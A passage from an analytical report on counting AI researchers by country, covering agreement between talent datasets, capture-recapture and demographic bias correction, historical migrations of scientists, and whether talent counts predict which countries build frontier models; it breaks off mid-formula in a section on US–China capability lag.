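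The direction of the latest year's flows is much less certain. Zeki and LinkedIn both report nonzero net flows in 2025 for 19 countries. The table groups these countries by direction of flow, using the last point of LinkedIn's 2021–25 series.

| | LinkedIn: gain | LinkedIn: loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zeki: gain | Denmark, France, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | None |
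| Zeki: loss | Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Singapore, Sweden | Brazil, India, Israel, South Korea |

The two sources agree on 12 of the 19 countries. Tossing a coin for each country would produce at least that much agreement about 18% of the time. Some of the 12 are also very weak cases, such as France, where Zeki's data show a gain of one person over the year.

In all seven disagreements, Zeki's data show a loss and LinkedIn's show a gain. This may be partly because Zeki's chart appears to include only moves between its 21 countries, so one country can gain only if another loses. LinkedIn's countries can all gain at once, because people may arrive from the many places outside its sample.

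### Agreement that comes from shared data

Two sources can agree because they contain the same mistake. Zeki selects people by what they have published or built, but it takes their locations from career histories on the open web and also buys data from outside vendors. Stanford HAI reports that Zeki bases its list of industries broadly on LinkedIn's. If engineers in one country rarely update their profiles after moving, any company that relies on those profiles will probably place some of them in the wrong country. Agreement between Zeki and LinkedIn about which countries are losing talent is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and visa records.

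Conference counts overlap even more. The Economist's sample of authors, its count of lead authors and AI World's count of institutions all indicate a Chinese lead, but all three use papers from NeurIPS 2025. Comparing them can reveal arithmetic errors and the effect of different ways of giving credit, but it cannot show whether NeurIPS authors are representative of frontier talent, because any bias in who submits papers affects all three.

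Sources that use different data can also agree because they share a method. France has a higher proportion of women than Germany in Zeki's data (25% against 22%), in LinkedIn's (31% against 25%) and in the top tier of Pal and colleagues (24.6% against 19.3%). The companies behind all three datasets infer gender largely from first names, although LinkedIn uses members' own statements or pronouns where it has them. A rule that misclassified common French names would therefore raise or lower the French figure in every source.

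Sometimes two reports agree only because they repeat the same number. Pal and colleagues write that India accounts for over 16% of the global AI workforce. They took this figure from a Fortune India article about a study by the investment company Prosus and BCG, not from Revelio's data. The article appears to describe professionals of Indian origin, including people working in California or London. A reader who finds the 16% in both reports might think that two datasets agree on the size of India's AI workforce, but there is only one estimate, and it may describe a different group.

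### Estimating the people on neither list

Overlap between sources can also be useful. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish are in the next catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many people are missing from two lists of names:

total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both

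Suppose one list has 10,000 conference authors, another has 8,000 people with AI career profiles, and 4,000 names appear on both. Half of the people with profiles are authors. If the same is true of everyone in the field, the field has 10,000 × 8,000 / 4,000 = 20,000 people. The two lists contain 14,000 different people, so about 6,000 are on neither.

The weak point is the assumption that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose the true total is 30,000, so 27% of the field has a profile, and authors are 1.5 times as likely as average to have one. Then 40% of the 10,000 authors have profiles, and the overlap is again 4,000. The formula therefore still gives 20,000, which is a third too low. That estimate leaves 6,000 people on neither list, when the true number is 16,000.

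In general, if authors are *k* times as likely as the average person in the field to have a profile:

estimated total = true total / *k*

The two lists alone are not enough to estimate *k*. They show there are at least 14,000 people but set no upper limit. The estimate could also be too high. In a worldwide count, many authors live in China and have no LinkedIn profile, so *k* could be below 1.

Splitting the lists into groups can remove some of this error. In the example, suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 people work at universities and the other 20,000 at secretive laboratories, where people are less likely to publish and less likely to keep a detailed profile.

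| | Authors | Profiles | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7,500 | 4,800 | 3,600 | 10,000 |
| Secretive laboratories | 2,500 | 3,200 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Both groups pooled | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The two separate estimates add up to the correct 30,000, while pooling everyone gives 20,000. Estimating the groups separately works only if, within each group, being on one list is unrelated to being on the other. People who never publish and have no profile would still distort the laboratory estimate. A third list, such as the contributors named in laboratories' technical reports, would let an analyst test whether, among the people on it, authors are more likely to have profiles. The analyst would still have to make an assumption about people on none of the three lists.

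Mistakes in compiling or matching the lists also change the estimate. If an analyst failed to match 10% of the people on both lists, perhaps because of common names such as Wei Zhang, the overlap would fall to 3,600 and the estimate would rise by 11% to about 22,200. If 1,000 of the 8,000 profiles belonged to people outside the field, none of them authors, removing them would cut the estimate from 20,000 to 17,500.

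Both lists must also cover the same kind of person in the same place and year. It would make no sense to apply the formula to Zeki's 48,520 German authors and inventors and the 17,000 Germans in Pal and colleagues' top tier, because many of the people Zeki counts are outside the field that Pal and colleagues describe. A better test would define a narrow group, such as people who have helped train large models, and search both Zeki and Revelio for its members. Both databases have the names needed, but their published figures don't include the overlap.

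### What demographers do with biased data

Demographers have a similar problem counting migrants in general. Official surveys are reasonably representative but slow, while social media companies have up-to-date counts of a biased group. Facebook's advertising system, for example, lets anyone look up the approximate number of users in a state who used to live in Mexico. Emilio Zagheni and co-authors showed in 2017 that the bias in such counts was large but fairly regular across ages and countries of origin, so it could be corrected.

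Alexander, Polimis and Zagheni (2020), in *Combining social media and survey data to nowcast migrant stocks*, built a model for the United States. They calculated a correction for each age group and state by comparing Facebook's January 2017 figures with the 2016 American Community Survey, a large official survey that asks where people were born. They applied these corrections to later Facebook figures. They also extrapolated the survey's trends since 2001, then combined the two estimates, giving less weight to Facebook because its errors were larger.

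They tested the model by predicting the 2017 survey results for men from three countries. Adding Facebook data to the survey trends reduced the typical error by 21% for Indian men, 2.5% for Mexican men and less than 1% for German men. Most of the accuracy came from the survey. For Indian men aged 25 to 34, the Facebook data made the estimates worse, and the model also did relatively poorly for Indian migrants in the West Coast states. Young Indian men on the West Coast probably resemble the AI workforce more than any other group in the study, so the average improvement for India may be a poor guide to how well such a model would count AI researchers.

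The model assumes that Facebook's bias stays the same over time, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that it does. *A Framework for Estimating Migrant Stocks Using Digital Traces and Survey Data* (Rampazzo, Bijak and colleagues, 2021) combined Facebook data with the Labour Force Survey to estimate the number of migrants from 20 European countries in the United Kingdom. The bias changed sharply in March 2019, when Facebook changed how it identified migrants and its estimates shifted by 48% on average, although migrants had not left on that scale. The researchers could correct for the change because they had collected figures from before and after it. LinkedIn's redefinitions of AI talent in 2019 and 2023 could create similar breaks in its data.

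Britain had no reliable total to check against, so Rampazzo and colleagues assumed that the survey undercounted migrants by 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on their country of origin. They based these assumptions on earlier research, the 2011 census and their own judgement. The model then estimated an overall undercount of 25% in 2018, with a 95% interval of 13% to 37%, and 20% in 2019.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. When the researchers set the survey's undercount to 4% for every country, the estimated undercount disappeared. When they set it to 30%, the estimated undercount was 33% for 2018 and 30% for 2019. The Facebook data mainly narrowed the range, since without them the 2018 interval ran from an overcount of 77% to an undercount of 25%. Zagheni, a co-author, concluded that "we cannot trust either data source on its own", according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic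 Research (2021).

The group has since tested its estimates against a census. Rampazzo, Bijak and colleagues (2026), in *Migrant Age Profiles Reconciling Digital Trace and Survey Data*, estimated the ages and sexes of the ten largest European migrant groups in Britain. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Combining Facebook and survey data improves estimates of migrant populations* reports that the 2019 estimates were substantially closer to the 2021 census than an alternative model's. The comparison is imperfect because the census covers only England and Wales and took place two years later, but it is a much stronger test than comparing one set of profiles with another.

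### What the same approach would need for AI researchers

The demographers' studies cover migrants in general, so their corrections cannot be applied to AI researchers. Among the AI talent counts in the table, the closest equivalent is Revelio's extra weighting of jobs and places with few profiles. The demographers' models go further than any published method described so far, because they estimate the bias of each source and carry the uncertainty through to the final count.

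The main obstacle is the lack of a trustworthy count to correct against. A general survey would be too small even if it asked about AI. The Labour Force Survey's yearly sample covers about 360,000 people, or roughly one Briton in 190, so it would include only about 180 of Zeki's 34,370 British authors and inventors. The margin of error from sampling alone would be about 15%, or 5,000 people, while Zeki's net flow for Britain is 62 people a year. Such a survey might help to correct an estimate of the stock but could not detect the flow.

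Several narrower sources could provide part of a reference count. The National Science Foundation's survey of PhD graduates covers one part of the American workforce, and payroll records from the leading laboratories could cover another. A hand count of everyone doing frontier work in a single city, such as Zurich, would show what share of them LinkedIn or Zeki finds. Analysts would need to repeat these counts to see whether the bias they measure is changing.

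Surveys of users would also help. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research describes a study that compared people's self-reported migration with Meta's aggregated estimates, looking for errors caused by multiple accounts or by VPNs, which can hide a user's location. Asking a random sample of LinkedIn members what work they do and when they last moved country would give similar corrections for estimates of AI talent. Rampazzo and colleagues note that their framework could include data from LinkedIn's advertising system.

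### Ranges a careful user could give

Until someone builds such a model, users can at least work out how far the known errors could move a figure. Pal and colleagues count about 17,000 people in Germany's top tier, or 14.5% of the country's AI workforce. If their language model finds 80% of the true specialists and correctly excludes 90% of everyone else, correcting for misclassification gives about 7,600 specialists. If it finds only 60% but correctly excludes 95% of the others, the corrected figure is about 20,300. Both pairs of error rates are consistent with the published accuracy.

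The database omits some specialists. If it covers 70–90% of all specialists, the range widens to roughly 8,000–29,000. A reasonable summary would be 15,000, give or take a factor of two. The number able to help build the most capable systems is smaller and even less certain, because nobody has measured what share of the top tier could do so.

For China, a ratio to the United States is easier to defend than a headcount. China had about 40% of ICLR 2026 posters and the United States about 30%, and the shares were roughly reversed among the most selective papers. This suggests that China's stock is between three-quarters and one and a third times the American one. The true ratio could lie outside this range because the shares leave out researchers who do not publish.

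The table below compares Zeki's and LinkedIn's net flows, each as a share of that source's stock. It gives both LinkedIn values for countries where Stanford HAI published two.

| Country | Zeki, 2025 net flow as a share of stock | LinkedIn, 2025 net flow as a share of stock | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.1% | +1.0% or +1.4% | A gain, probably under 2% |
| India | −0.4% | −1.3% | A loss of around 1% |
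| Israel | −0.4% | −0.5% | A loss of around half a percent |
| Germany | −0.1% | +0.1% or +0.9% | Direction unknown |
| Canada | −0.3% | +0.1% or +1.2% | Direction unknown |

Israel is the only country in the table where the two sources nearly match. For Germany and Canada, the net flow appears small and its direction is uncertain.

The estimate for the latest year should also allow for later revisions. Zeki's early-2025 report had the US breaking even in 2024, but its later data show a gain of about 1,560 people, though a change in the countries covered may explain part of the difference. If the 2025 figure of 312 rose by as much, it would reach nearly 1,900. Someone who needs a number for 2025 could therefore use a range of 300 to 1,900 authors and inventors until the next edition provides a second estimate for that year.

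## What past migrations of scientists show about the spread of technology

Counts of researchers help forecast technology only if technical ability moves with people. This is usually hard to test, because scientists tend to move to places that are already doing well. If a city's laboratories improve after 50 chemists arrive, the chemists may have caused the improvement or may have come because they expected it. Economists therefore study cases in which government policy, political collapse or death determined which scientists left and when.

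### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Where scientists move could matter even when anyone can read their papers, because some of what they know may not be written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology and distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be. A baker who can tell by touch when dough is ready has tacit knowledge, and an apprentice learns it by working beside her.

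MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In The Independent, they recall that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller to stay away from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos because the design work there looked too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that proved harder than the physicists had expected.

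There is also evidence on the other side. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore once asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But a design on paper leaves out much of the work that occupied those thousands of people. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists physicists and chemists among the prerequisites for a weapon, alongside enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The historical studies try to measure how much skilled people contribute alongside these other inputs.

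### Chemists forced out of Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. The authorities dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

The economists sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into technology classes. At least one of the émigrés held a patent in 60 of these classes. The comparison group was another 106 classes in which other German chemists held patents but the émigrés did not. The economists then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own.

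| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Classes with patents by other German chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The number of patents rose by about 108 more in the émigré classes than in the comparison classes. Economists call this a difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected one. After adjusting for the age of each technology and other influences, Moser and colleagues estimated the effect at 75 patents. That is 31% of the average in the comparison classes, or about 50% of the émigré classes' own average before 1933.

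The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown in parallel. The gap between them was steady before 1933, which supports the assumption. But the émigré fields were about four years younger on average, and young fields may grow faster anyway. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class its own earlier trend, the estimates for many individual years were no longer statistically significant.

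The émigrés might also have chosen promising American fields once they arrived. To address this, the economists predicted émigrés' American fields from those in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, since the chemists could hardly have chosen these earlier fields with American prospects in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%. Moser and colleagues think the simpler method understates the effect, partly because prejudice kept émigrés out of the best positions. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking Jewish. The higher estimate is more than twice the other, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

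Classes with a single émigré patent had no clear increase in American patents, while those with three or more gained about 130 a year. The effect built up slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than two decades after the first dismissals.

Americans who had already patented in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. The growth came from new inventors, about 58 more per class per year than expected from the comparison group, and roughly three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Some learned directly from the émigrés. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré together had eight inventions before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in émigré fields. But many of the 47 were presumably young in 1933 and would have patented more as they got older anyway.

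Dividing the whole effect among 26 professors would be wrong because Moser and colleagues also identified 62 younger German chemists who emigrated, 34 of them to the United States, and found them active in the same fields.

### Mathematicians and a fixed number of jobs

The collapse of the Soviet Union brought a different result. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other and specialised differently. In the late 1980s the Soviets published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. They compared Americans whose subjects overlapped with the Soviets' to those whose subjects did not.

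Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose mix of subjects exactly matched the Soviet mix published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008, a loss of about a third compared with the American average of 6.8. But few Americans came close to an exact match. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the correlation between their subjects and the Soviet ones averaged 0.09.

The economists also used careers before 1992 to predict how much each group would have published afterwards.

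| Papers per year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The émigrés wrote 371 papers a year, but established Americans wrote 607 fewer than predicted, so the total was 236 lower than predicted, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The predictions are rough, since they were also off by 39% for the Americans least affected. But the losses of the most exposed mathematicians persisted when Borjas and Doran accounted for year-to-year changes in each field, so a general shift in interest, such as towards statistics, would not explain them.

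A shortage of posts probably explains why some American mathematicians stopped publishing after Soviet mathematicians arrived. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in mathematics departments that award PhDs grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990 and 1994. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused. Young Americans whose interests were similar to those of the Soviet mathematicians were the most likely to stop publishing.

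A comparison between countries suggests that the émigrés' presence mattered, as well as the arrival of Soviet papers in Western journals. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where the émigrés added more to the existing workforce and where local mathematicians competed more in international journals. These two factors account for about 80% of the differences in losses among the ten countries, although two variables can easily fit ten points well. Across all 26 countries in the study, they account for 17% to 37%.

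### Why the two cases differ

Neither study found that newcomers made established specialists more productive. The studies differ on total output, partly because they counted different people. The growth in chemistry came from new inventors, whereas Borjas and Doran's totals include only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, and so leave out anyone whom Soviet ideas later drew into mathematics.

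Borjas and Doran examined doctoral students separately. Those with a Soviet adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but only about 3% of students had one. Students whose American advisers had research interests similar to the Soviets' published less, and the net effect on the average student was slightly negative. This suggests that the totals don't hide a large gain among students, although output per student would not reflect an increase in the number of students.

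Chemists also had more room to expand than mathematicians, because patent offices do not limit the number of patents, while journals have limited space and universities have limited posts. Moser and colleagues suggest that mathematicians competed for resources that were fixed in the short run. In Borjas and Doran's data, the losses were at least as large in 2000–08 as in the 1990s, so the short run would have to be very long, though the number of posts could have stayed tight throughout. A country whose AI companies are hiring quickly is probably closer to the chemists' case. A country whose returning researchers all compete for a few professorships may gain little beyond the researchers themselves.

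### Which ideas travelled

American citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose by about 40% relative to trend, according to Borjas and Doran. That increase includes every route by which ideas could spread, such as conferences, letters and migration. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, isolated the part due to migration by comparing 1980–1990 papers by Russian scientists who later moved to the United States with papers from the same period by those who did not. She matched the two groups of papers on characteristics that included their earlier citations, and counted only citations by US authors without a Russian co-author.

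After a scientist moved, US authors cited the papers the scientist had already published more than the matched ones. Ganguli describes the increase as small and lasting only a few years. It was larger in the life sciences and chemistry than in physics and mathematics, so mathematics, which Borjas and Doran studied, may be a field where migrants spread relatively few new ideas.

Ganguli's *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014), a summary of the later version, adds that the effect came mainly from papers that were already influential. Papers that Americans could already read, in translation or in international journals, also spread more. If migrants had mattered only because they brought unknown results, the least accessible papers should have gained most. Ganguli's interpretation is that people passed on tacit knowledge face to face, which made published work easier to use.

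The release of Soviet research also changed how mathematicians worked. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration*, found that teams grew more after 1990 in subfields where the Soviets had been strong. In counts that give every author full credit, like some of the NeurIPS counts, larger teams could look like growth in talent.

### What the country of origin loses

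The Soviet mathematicians who emigrated were about 9% of those active before the collapse, but they had written about 15% of the group's papers from 1978 to 1991. Those papers had received roughly 30% of the citations by 2009. Some of these citations came after the mathematicians had left, when Westerners could more easily notice their work, as Ganguli's results suggest. Even so, a headcount would understate the loss.

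It is less clear how much the people left behind suffer. Moser and colleagues cite Waldinger's studies of the dismissals in Germany, which found that colleagues who stayed did not publish measurably less. Doctoral students did worse, and departments that lost professors declined for a long time because they hired weaker replacements. A tally of researchers would not have shown this damage if the departments had filled every post.

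Sudden deaths provide another test, since they are unrelated to the prospects of the scientist's collaborators. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the unexpected deaths of 112 leading academic scientists. Their collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. UC San Diego reports that the study covered 8,220 collaborators, and that output fell most for those whose work overlapped most with the dead scientist's. Similarity of subject mattered more than physical proximity, so a scientist's departure may also reduce the output of collaborators in other countries.

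For a country losing a researcher to emigration, 5–8% is probably an upper limit on the harm to each collaborator, because emigrants can still write papers with people at home. The wider field may even benefit. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published fewer articles in the field, but everyone else published markedly more. An early draft put the rise at 8% relative to comparison fields, according to Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). The additional articles were unusually likely to be highly cited and often came from newcomers to the field, who may have been reluctant to challenge its leader.

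Emigrants can also send knowledge back. Kerr (2008), in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, used inventors' names on American patents to estimate their ethnic origin, and found from citations that knowledge spread through ethnic networks to the inventors' home countries. A 10% increase in a country's scientific integration with the United States through these communities was associated with a 1–3% increase in its manufacturing output. Since growth in the home country could produce more emigrant scientists, Kerr also used changes in American immigration quotas, which foreign manufacturers did not control. Names are a crude proxy for origin, however, because they would group an inventor whose family had lived in California for three generations with one who had arrived from Shanghai last year.

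Whether the knowledge emigrants send home makes up for their departure depends on what is measured. *Brain Drain or Brain Bank* (Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues, 2011) used patent citations for inventions from India to compare the knowledge inventors get from people nearby with what they get from Indians abroad. On average, emigration reduced access to knowledge in India, but contacts abroad were particularly valuable for India's most cited inventions.

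To apply this result, *f* can be defined as the help an emigrant gives people at home, as a fraction of the help they would have given by staying. Leaving aside the emigrants' own work, 100 departures harm the country as much as losing 100 × (1 − *f*) people completely. The Indian study implies that *f* is below 1 for a typical invention, and it is probably higher for the best ones. Nobody has estimated *f* for AI.

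Other benefits to the home country are less consistent. McKenzie and Gibson, in *The Economic Consequences of "Brain Drain" of the Best and Brightest*, tracked top students from five countries wherever they went. Many returned, and most of the emigrants from poorer countries sent money home, but few took part in trade or foreign investment.

### Returnees with larger budgets

China's Young Thousand Talents programme is a more recent case. According to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*, the government set it up in 2010 for scientists under 40, with income subsidies and grants to start a research group. Very few non-Chinese people took part. The programme provides weaker evidence than migrations caused by dismissals or political collapse, because the scientists chose to return and the programme selected among them.

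Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, found that the recruits were strong researchers but, as a group, below the top category before they returned to China. After returning, they published more than their peers overseas, in both higher- and lower-ranked journals. The gain was mainly in papers they supervised as last author, and Shi and colleagues attribute it to more funding and larger teams. The programme may also have picked people whose output was about to rise anyway.

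If the explanation is right, the same scientists would have produced less with the budgets they had abroad, so a researcher doesn't bring a fixed amount of technical capacity from one country to another. This makes it hard to judge what returnees to Chinese AI companies brought with them, because their employers also gave them money and staff.

### What to record about a move

National totals are too coarse to show the effects found in these studies. There were few German chemists, but whole areas of American chemistry grew after they arrived. If 50 specialists in training large models left a country and 50 people who classify medical images arrived, net flow would be zero, but the country might have lost much of its ability to build frontier systems. Flows by specialty would show this. So would the number of people who joined the same laboratory, since fields with several émigré patents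 gained far more than those with one.

Analysts also need to allow time between a move and its effect. Comparing each year's arrivals with the same year's patents would have missed most of the émigré chemists' influence. The delay is probably shorter for AI researchers, who publish and build much faster than chemists obtained patents (an average of 3.3 years from application to issue), but these studies give no figure for it. Recorded dates of moves can also be wrong. Ganguli dated each migration from the scientist's first paper with a US address, which she calls a very noisy measure, and Zeki's data may similarly miss newcomers until they publish.

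Some scientists who take a post abroad keep their old one. The wider Thousand Talents Plan often let recruits keep their American posts while working in China, whereas the programme for young scientists required full-time work there (Axios, *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*, 2023). Someone with two posts could be counted as American, Chinese or both.

A rise in arrivals can also increase the number of people leaving a field. In American mathematics, the arrival of experienced Soviet researchers pushed some young Americans out of research. A forecast of a country's stock that assumes constant departures would miss this effect. Counting vacancies and new posts alongside arrivals would give some warning of it.

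## Whether talent counts can forecast which countries reach the frontier

Forecasters who start from a count of researchers rely on an argument they rarely write out. It has four premises:

1. The count tracks the people who can build frontier systems, at least well enough to rank countries.
2. The supply of these people limits a country's progress more than computing power or money does.
3. The ability to build such systems moves between countries mainly when these people do.
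4. The figures come out early enough to be useful before the outcome is known.

If all four premises hold, a country with a large or growing count will tend to reach the frontier. But modest doubts about each premise add up. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be only 24%.

### A check on 2025

We can check whether the counts track the right people by comparing them with what each country built. Zeki counts about eight times as many authors and inventors in each of India and Germany as in South Korea. Stanford HAI credits South Korea with five notable models in 2025, and its chart shows none for India or Germany.

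The chart covers only selected countries, so a missing country might still have produced a model. Germany almost certainly did not, because the index counts two models for all of Europe, and France and the United Kingdom account for both. India could have produced at most a few. The seven places in the chart add up to 89 models and the full list has 95, so at least six came from elsewhere or have no country attached. But every developer that the index lists with two or more models is American, Chinese or South Korean.

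The table also includes The Economist's count of NeurIPS lead authors by country, which MUFG's bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces. The expected figures assume that every country produced models at the American rate of 50 models per 220,520 authors and inventors, or per 1,810 lead authors.

| Country | Authors and inventors | Models expected | NeurIPS lead authors | Models expected | Notable models in the chart |
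|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50,460 | 11 | 86 or fewer | 2 or fewer | none shown |
| Germany | 48,520 | 11 | 210 | 6 | none shown |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 8 | 230 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 7 | 140 | 4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 1 | 244 | 7 | 5 |

Zeki's count is a very poor predictor here. Counting only people with PhDs helps a little, but it still predicts five models for India and seven for Germany. The conference count does much better on South Korea, which it ranks third in the world, and on India, which it places outside the top ten, but it still predicts six models for Germany. NeurIPS took place in December 2025, after companies had released nearly all of these models, so the match is a correlation rather than a forecast.

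The number of notable models is also an imperfect forecasting target. LG AI Research made four of South Korea's five notable models, so one company's decision to invest largely determined the country's count. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*, LG's notable models include one for pathology images, which is far from a frontier system.

Britain's score depends on which country gets credit for Google DeepMind's models. Epoch AI labels the laboratory's Gemini models as both American and British in its capability data, but the index counts only one notable model for Britain in a year when Google produced 12. Counting Google's models for both countries could raise Britain's total to 13, ahead of South Korea. Epoch AI's separate list of large-scale models includes 42 from Britain, almost as many as the 45 from the whole European Union.

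### People and computing power

Germany had more NeurIPS lead authors than Canada, so a shortage of researchers probably does not explain why it has no models on the list. Building a frontier model also takes chips, electricity and someone willing to pay for them. Economists often combine inputs like these in a simple formula:

pace of progress = researchers^*a* × computing power^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the number of researchers affects the pace of progress. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%. At that value, a country with twice as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power would progress at 45% of the rival's pace.

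In this formula, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and the reverse. But if every researcher needs a fixed number of chips to run experiments, extra researchers without chips add nothing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which description is closer to reality, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Researchers and computing power substituted for each other easily in one version of their analysis but hardly at all in another.

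A new American rule may provide better evidence. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has used licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. It would still have the same engineers, so the company evidently believes that chips determine how fast it can release models. The estimate comes from unnamed people, and release dates are a rough measure of progress. Still, if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 while China's number of conference authors keeps growing, the second premise will look much weaker.

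Computing power doesn't determine everything either. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmark tests. Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released four months earlier, scored 147.4, and the error margins overlap. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computation to train its model. The Grok estimate is speculative, neither figure includes experiments before the final training run, and Moonshot had four more months to learn from other companies' work. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at training computation would have expected a far larger difference in scores.

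### Broad skills or a small elite

Whether to count 1.6 million AI workers or a few thousand leading researchers depends partly on what a country needs them for. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues for breadth in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change many industries but only after decades of adaptation. In his account of the late nineteenth century, Germany had outstanding scientists, but the United States gained more from new machinery because it trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led several electronics industries in the 1980s but had a weaker supply of software engineers.

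On this view, the software and data professionals in Pal and colleagues' middle tier matter more than NeurIPS authors. But Ding explains which countries gain economic power by using a technology widely. A forecast about the frontier is about a narrower kind of diffusion, the spread of the ability to build near-frontier models from one country to another. India's large AI workforce could make it a heavy user of AI even if Indian companies never build a leading model. The 2025 check is therefore no evidence against Ding, and his historical cases only weakly indicate who will build the next frontier system.

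The argument that a small elite is enough to reach the frontier is based on how few people some leading projects have needed. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees a month before it released GPT-4, and DeepSeek credited fewer than 150 people with research and engineering on V3. If a few hundred people are enough, countries with modest amounts of AI talent could reach the frontier, and their totals would matter less than whether the right few hundred people work together with enough chips.

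That argument may be getting weaker as the laboratories grow. Anthropic's workforce is more than 17 times as large as in late 2023, although many of the new employees sell and support its products. Laboratories also recruit their best engineers from a wider pool, so an elite is hard to sustain unless that pool is fairly large.

Breadth can also mean having many capable companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese laboratory loses its core team, several others can carry on. A national headcount would be the same whether 2,000 researchers worked for one company or for ten.

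### The American lead over China

A forecast for China has to include how far behind its models will be. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time a country's best models take to match a level that the world's best have already reached. Since companies release models every few months, a lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this. Suppose the leading American model scored 100 in January, a new one scored 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 106 in September. Matching the Chinese model to the weaker American model gives a lag of eight months, and matching it to the stronger one gives four. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives 5.6 months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines, which is similar to the last method.

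The choice of tests matters even more. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that the model scored 96% on one public mathematics contest, against 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%. The percentage gap can be this small despite a long lag if both countries' models score close to the maximum.

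CAISI combines its tests with a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It gives every model a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

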